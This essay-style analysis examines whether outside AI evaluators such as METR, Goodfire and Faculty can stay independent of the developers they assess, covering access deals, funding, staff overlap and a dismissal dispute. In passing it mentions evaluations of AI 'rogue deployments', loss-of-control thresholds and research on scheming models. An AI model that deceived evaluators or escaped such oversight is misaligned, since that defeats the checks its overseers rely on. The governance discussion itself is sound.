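The letter's protection from retaliation covers evaluators but does not mention the company employees who help them. This gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI dismissed the three, reportedly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. If so, it was enforcing the kind of confidentiality rule most companies have. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, instead emphasized how OpenAI was dealing with its evaluators. He wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access and scope. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. By his account, nobody had a good answer.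 All three consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise, and they argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

Mowshowitz, who quotes their statements, does not decide whether the dismissals were justified. He argues that they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators, and they could do so whichever account is right. An employee who is unsure what counts as inappropriate sharing has a good reason to say little, particularly on a sensitive subject such as why the company weakened a definition. OpenAI's list of approved contacts might reduce that uncertainty for employees on it, who at least know that the company wants them to talk, but employees who are not on it have more to fear.

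Balesni's career also shows how small this field is. He was the first author of the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming, and most of its authors worked at Apollo Research.

### Who pays, and who grants access next time

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, so a developer cannot threaten it with the loss of a fee. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, that would pay for roughly 120 to 240 basic audits, although METR also has a research programme to fund. METR seems to be shorter of researchers than of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

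METR accepts access and tokens, which in practice means free use of models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than its own evaluation. METR does not say how much they are worth.

METR relies far more on developers for access than for money. It lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and tested DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Every listed evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership. Outsiders can test a public chatbot without permission, but only the developer can give them access to a model that it uses internally.

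METR's position has improved. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR now has written terms with both companies, but OpenAI's cover only a first phase, and a company can let an agreement expire without giving a reason.

The report on the Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that this affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days at OpenAI, but the work took six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also praised the access they eventually had. They wrote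 that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

It was honest of them to disclose this, and nothing suggests that OpenAI threatened them, though it did not need to. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". The same pressure would apply to an evaluator deciding whether to criticize a definition. SecureBio has a reason to be careful because Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights once its review is finished. Transluce also has a reason, since it hopes to begin a second engagement in 2027.

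The letter's signatories proposed funding that would continue after an unflattering report and protections against retaliatory lawsuits. These would do much less to help an evaluator if the company invited somebody else next time, because the company's reason would be hard to prove.

Some evaluators also do business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Its planned work includes adversarial tests and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude. The open letter says evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess, and this partnership would probably count. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires that an evaluator hold no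 stake in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet that condition and still want to avoid upsetting a partner. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust what they report.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI discussed buying the company in the summer of 2026 for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, so OpenAI is a potential customer as well as the subject of its assessment. Declining the offer is some evidence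 of independence. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire therefore has little occasion to dispute how OpenAI defines a dangerous model.

### Shared funders, staff and outlook

Some critics think evaluators and developers are too close for any contract to make the evaluators independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names recurring on boards and staff lists. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the money, he says, comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. He asks how people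 would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

Bak-Coleman cites specific cases. An evaluator on METR's study of Anthropic's research speed was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could truthfully answer "No" to the AEF-1 question about staff working for both organizations at once. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist for that report does not show his previous job because the question covers only current employment. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties too, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks about the previous 48 months.

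METR can answer part of this. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the AEF-1 question required. He also quotes METR's stricter internal test, in which staff write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". But the evaluator stays on the project after disclosing a conflict, and readers have to work out for themselves how far to discount the result. Adding recent employment and pending job offers to the AEF-1 checklist would be easy and would catch both cases.

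The complaint about funders is harder to answer. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs, but he objects to the structure, whatever the individuals intend. That makes it difficult for any evaluator to clear itself. It also leaves open where else the money could come from, since fees from developers would create a more direct conflict of interest and governments have so far paid mainly for their own institutes. Evaluators' experience is also hard to separate from the developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and she could hardly have learned as much about frontier models elsewhere.

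For definitions, a shared outlook may matter more than a shared donor. An evaluator whose supporters care most about catastrophe has strong reason to call a developer's threshold for loss of control too lax, but much less reason to say that the list of dangers should include data labellers' working conditions. Bak-Coleman has his own outlook. He calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", and he would presumably object to some definitions that METR thinks too weak. The letter's condition that companies embed evaluators with different expertise is a partial remedy for a shared outlook. The letter's signatories include staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the few organisations in the forum that Bak-Coleman exempts from his description. But none of the four evaluators that OpenAI chose for its pilot is there to study bias, labour or privacy.

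Evaluators have sometimes set developers' definitions aside and kept their access. METR assessed four companies on rogue deployments, a concept it defined itself, and in May 2026 it told Anthropic that the company's case on automated research was inadequate. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. Transluce used clinicians' definitions to test chatbots on mental health, with help from OpenAI, which then picked it for the pilot. Both evaluators added questions to those the companies were already asking. Neither told a company that a model it had judged to be below a threshold and released would have exceeded a better threshold, which is the finding most likely to keep an evaluator from being invited back.
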